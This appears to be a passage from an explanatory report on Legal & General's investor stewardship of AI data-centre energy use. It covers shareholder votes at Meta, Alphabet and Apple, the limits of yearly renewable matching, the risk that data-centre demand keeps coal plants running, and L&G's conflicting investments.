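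A shareholder proposal may have more influence before the vote than after it. In 2024 shareholders asked several North American banks to disclose how their financing of clean energy compared with their financing of fossil fuels. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Royal Bank of Canada agreed, and the shareholders withdrew their proposals. A bank that agrees gives up little and avoids an embarrassing vote. Apple could also have reached an agreement in its talks with LGIM, but it chose to face the vote.

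All eight of Apple's directors won election at the same meeting with at least 93% of the vote. So most of the shareholders who wanted the AI report also voted for all of the directors, even though the board had refused to produce it.

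## What L&G asks about the energy use of AI data centres

L&G has been more specific about the electricity that AI uses than about how companies govern AI. Since 2025 its stewardship team has been talking to companies across the data-centre business: chip makers, utilities, property companies and the technology companies that run very large "hyperscale" sites. *L&G Presses Meta for Clearer Climate Plan as AI Power Demand Grows* (Carrilho, 2026) describes this work, citing L&G's engagement disclosures and Bloomberg, and names only Meta as a target.

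### Why L&G approaches the whole supply chain

L&G wants to know how exposed each kind of company is to the energy and environmental risks of AI. It makes sense to ask all of them, because several companies affect how much pollution a data centre causes. Meta chooses where to build and what power to buy, the chip maker's design affects how much electricity each calculation takes, and the local utility helps decide whether an old coal plant keeps running. A property company may choose the concrete used in the building.

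As a universal owner, L&G can also lose money when one of these industries passes a risk to another. For example, a utility might build a gas plant to supply a data centre. If the data centre closed ten years later, the technology company could leave the utility's shareholders or customers to pay for the rest of the plant.

The approach closely resembles the Climate Impact Pledge, the programme behind L&G's minimum climate standards. Legal & General's *Our Climate and nature transition plan 2026* (2026) says the programme covers 20 sectors, chosen to include both the supply and demand sides of the move to clean energy. L&G scores companies on about 80 data points and holds deeper talks with a smaller group it considers influential. In those talks it looks for bottlenecks that stop companies from switching to clean energy, and a shortage of clean power for data centres is one.

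The climate programme also has penalties, which L&G's work on AI governance lacks. In 2025 L&G identified 245 companies for votes against management based on their data, and 28 based on its closer assessments. It can also exclude companies from funds worth £236 billion, about a fifth of the money it manages, and 15 companies were on the exclusion list at the end of the year.

Voting against the chair over climate would achieve little at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote. It could matter more at a utility or a chip maker with no controlling founder. L&G cast such a vote against Henry Samueli at Broadcom in 2025, although it is not known to have linked the vote to data centres.

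L&G has kept its climate commitments while some large American managers have retreated from theirs. Hillingdon Council's *Responsible Investments Update* (2026), a paper for the London borough's pensions committee, reports that L&G is staying in the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. This voluntary group suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock and others had left, and relaunched in 2026 with looser terms.

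### What L&G wants to know from Meta

L&G thinks Meta could explain more clearly how it balances "speed to power", meaning quick access to electricity, against the need for a clean and reliable supply. Meta has good reason to hurry, because in July 2026 it expected to make capital investments of $130–145 billion that year, and a data centre full of AI chips earns nothing until it has power. Data centres often take less time to build than the transmission lines or nuclear plants needed to supply them, so gas may be the quickest option.

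L&G also asks what role natural gas will play in powering data centres. Carrilho reports that Meta has supported gas-fired generation linked to major new data centres in the United States. A gas plant emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity, but one that opens in 2027 could still be running in the 2050s. To judge Meta's plans, an investor would need to know how much gas capacity they involve, how many hours a year it will run and when it will close.

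L&G has a financial reason to ask this as well as an environmental one. In June 2026 it argued that investors were underestimating the pace of the energy transition, according to Insurance Journal's *UK’s Legal & General Says Energy Transition Is ‘Alive and Well’* (2026). If L&G is right, some new gas plants may become unprofitable before their owners recover the cost of building them.

L&G's other request concerns emissions from making servers, equipment and buildings. These come under Scope 3, the accounting category for emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain, such as at its suppliers. Making steel, concrete and chips causes a lot of emissions, and Meta cannot remove them by buying clean electricity for its data centres. Under standard accounting rules, companies count all the emissions from making a server in the year they acquire it, so a construction boom raises the total immediately.

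Meta says it is working on lower-carbon concrete, recycled metals and plastics, and the reuse of hardware. These measures should reduce the emissions from each building, but total emissions may not fall if Meta is putting up many more buildings, so L&G needs figures as well as a list of projects.

### How a data centre can keep a coal plant open

L&G fears that demand from data centres will lead utilities to close coal and gas plants later than planned. Suppose a utility intends to shut a coal plant in 2028, but a new data centre will need 300 megawatts around the clock from 2027, even on still winter nights. If the wind farms, batteries and power lines that could supply this power won't be ready until 2033, the easiest solution is to run the coal plant for five more years. Generating 300 megawatts from coal releases about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the delay would add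 about 13 million tonnes.

The utility can decide to keep the coal plant open without any request from the technology company, and it reports the plant's emissions in its own Scope 1 figures. An investor who looked only at the technology company's accounts could miss them.

It is hard to prove that a particular data centre delayed a particular closure, because utilities also respond to fuel prices, government policy and demand from other customers. L&G says only that data centres could have this effect. But a utility knows which customers its forecasts depend on, so L&G may learn more about the problem from utilities than from Meta.

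### Why matching a year's electricity use is not enough

Meta says that every year since 2020 it has matched all the electricity it uses with clean and renewable energy. It also says that the projects it has backed are adding over 30 gigawatts of clean capacity to grids worldwide. Even if both claims are true, a Meta data centre could still run on gas for much of the day.

For example, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. Its owner could match 100% of that on paper by buying the output of a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours. But during those eight hours the data centre uses only 800 megawatt-hours of the solar power, and the rest goes to other customers. For the other 16 hours it takes 1,600 megawatt-hours, two-thirds of its total, from other sources on the grid. The solar farm might also be in another state.

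Yearly matching still has some value. If the solar farm was built only because of the contract, its spare output at midday can replace coal or gas power that other customers would have used. The benefit is smaller on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at midday, and the solar farm can't help a utility close a plant that the utility needs at night.

In 2020, Google set itself a stricter goal of running on carbon-free energy "everywhere, at all times" by 2030. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) contrasts yearly totals with the power that runs the servers. The article is on the blog of GreenSeal, which sells services for making software more energy-efficient and so has an interest in the subject.

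Meta's nuclear contracts deal with part of the problem, because nuclear plants run at night. The company said in January 2026 that its latest agreements could support up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035. However, that figure includes existing plants, which add clean power only if they would otherwise have closed or produced less. The 2035 date is also late for data centres that need electricity now.

### The votes at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon

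L&G took its concerns to a vote on a shareholder proposal at Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026. The campaign group As You Sow and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) led the investors who filed it. PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces their request that Meta explain in a report how it would keep its emissions promises as AI and new data centres used more electricity. Meta could leave out proprietary information and keep the cost reasonable.

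Meta's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the company's existing reports, renewable energy purchases and wider sustainability strategy already gave shareholders enough information. L&G voted for it, citing the growing electricity and water needs of generative AI and the risk that utilities would keep coal and gas plants open for longer.

The proposal failed, with about 343 million votes in favour and 4.61 billion against, or 6.9% support. Because Zuckerberg has extra votes, that figure is a poor guide to what other shareholders wanted. Open MIC's count for the 2024 misinformation proposal at Meta allows a rough estimate of their support. That proposal won about 17% of all votes and 53.6% of the votes that insiders did not control, so outside shareholders cast about 32% of the total. The same share in 2026 would be about 1.57 billion votes. If every insider voted against the climate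 proposal, about 22% of outside votes supported it. The estimate ignores abstentions and would be wrong if the insiders' share had changed much in two years.

So most outside shareholders seem to have sided with the board, which put L&G in the minority among them. Zuckerberg's extra votes widened the margin of defeat, but on these assumptions the proposal would have received only about 18% even if every share had carried one vote.

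Support appears to have grown. An earlier proposal asked Meta for a plan to produce new renewable capacity, or equivalent emissions cuts, to cover the demand from its growing data centres. It received 3.25% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on climate transition plan (1.5C aligned) at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The 2026 proposal received about twice that share, but it was easier to support because it asked Meta only to explain how it would keep its existing promises.

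Shareholders also asked Alphabet and Amazon to explain how they would reconcile their climate commitments with the electricity demand of data centres (García Villarejo, 2026, *La IA abre un nuevo frente climático para las grandes tecnológicas*). The Alphabet proposal received 7.35% of the vote. Alphabet's founders also have extra votes, and the same method, applied to Open MIC's figures for Alphabet, gives outside support of about 19%. Carrilho gives L&G's position only on the Meta proposal, though L&G's reasons would apply just as well to the other two.

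### What Meta has done since the vote

In July 2026, less than two months after the meeting, Meta left RE100, a group of companies committed to using only renewable electricity. It still said it would match its data centres' consumption with clean and renewable energy.

In November Meta disclosed that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen 45% in 2025, during its AI building boom (Harder, *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, 2026). It also said it would re-evaluate the "timelines" for its 2030 net-zero goal and its carbon intensity target (BusinessGreen, *Meta to re-evaluate 'timelines' for 2030 net zero goal*, 2026).

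These disclosures strengthen L&G's case for the report. In the spring, Meta's board had told shareholders that they already had enough information about how the company would meet its climate goals. Six months after the vote, the company was reconsidering when it would meet them. But the disclosures are not a success for L&G, because it had asked how Meta would keep its commitments and Meta may now postpone them. There is also no sign that L&G's questions or its vote prompted Meta to publish the new figures.

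Meta's competitors have similar trouble. Cruz calculates from the companies' own data that the four largest cloud and AI providers emit roughly 60–80% more than they did around the time they made their climate promises. In its 2024 environmental report, Google attributed a rise in emissions since 2019 partly to data-centre energy use, according to Scottish Widows' *AI energy and resource use*.

### L&G's own investments in data centres and clean power

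L&G also invests in data centres and clean power, so it has a stake in how technology companies answer its questions. Its private markets business manages £71 billion in property, infrastructure and private loans, and its L&G NTR Clean Power (Europe) Fund buys wind, solar and energy-storage projects. L&G specialists Tyrrell and Uebel wrote in *Digital infrastructure* that data centres dominated digital infrastructure deals in early 2026. An L&G webinar, summarised by the website Asset Physics, presented data centres as a potential aid to the energy transition if paired with the right mix of clean generation and storage.

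These interests conflict. A wind farm owner gains when Meta buys more clean power, which is also what L&G's stewardship team wants. But a data centre owner gains from a fast grid connection even if the electricity comes from gas, and L&G's shares in Meta could also rise if the company builds quickly and deals with emissions later.

No known L&G policy deals specifically with this conflict. LGIM said in its report on 2023 that its stewardship team decided votes independently of the portfolio managers, which offers some protection. The 2026 transition plan puts more weight on cooperation and describes the team as working directly with investment teams across asset classes.

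L&G could reduce the suspicion of a double standard by publishing the same information about its own data centres that it wants from Meta. It requires new developments and major refurbishments in its property portfolio to set net-zero targets and to study the emissions from construction and operation. Where those rules apply to a data centre, L&G should already have much of the information.
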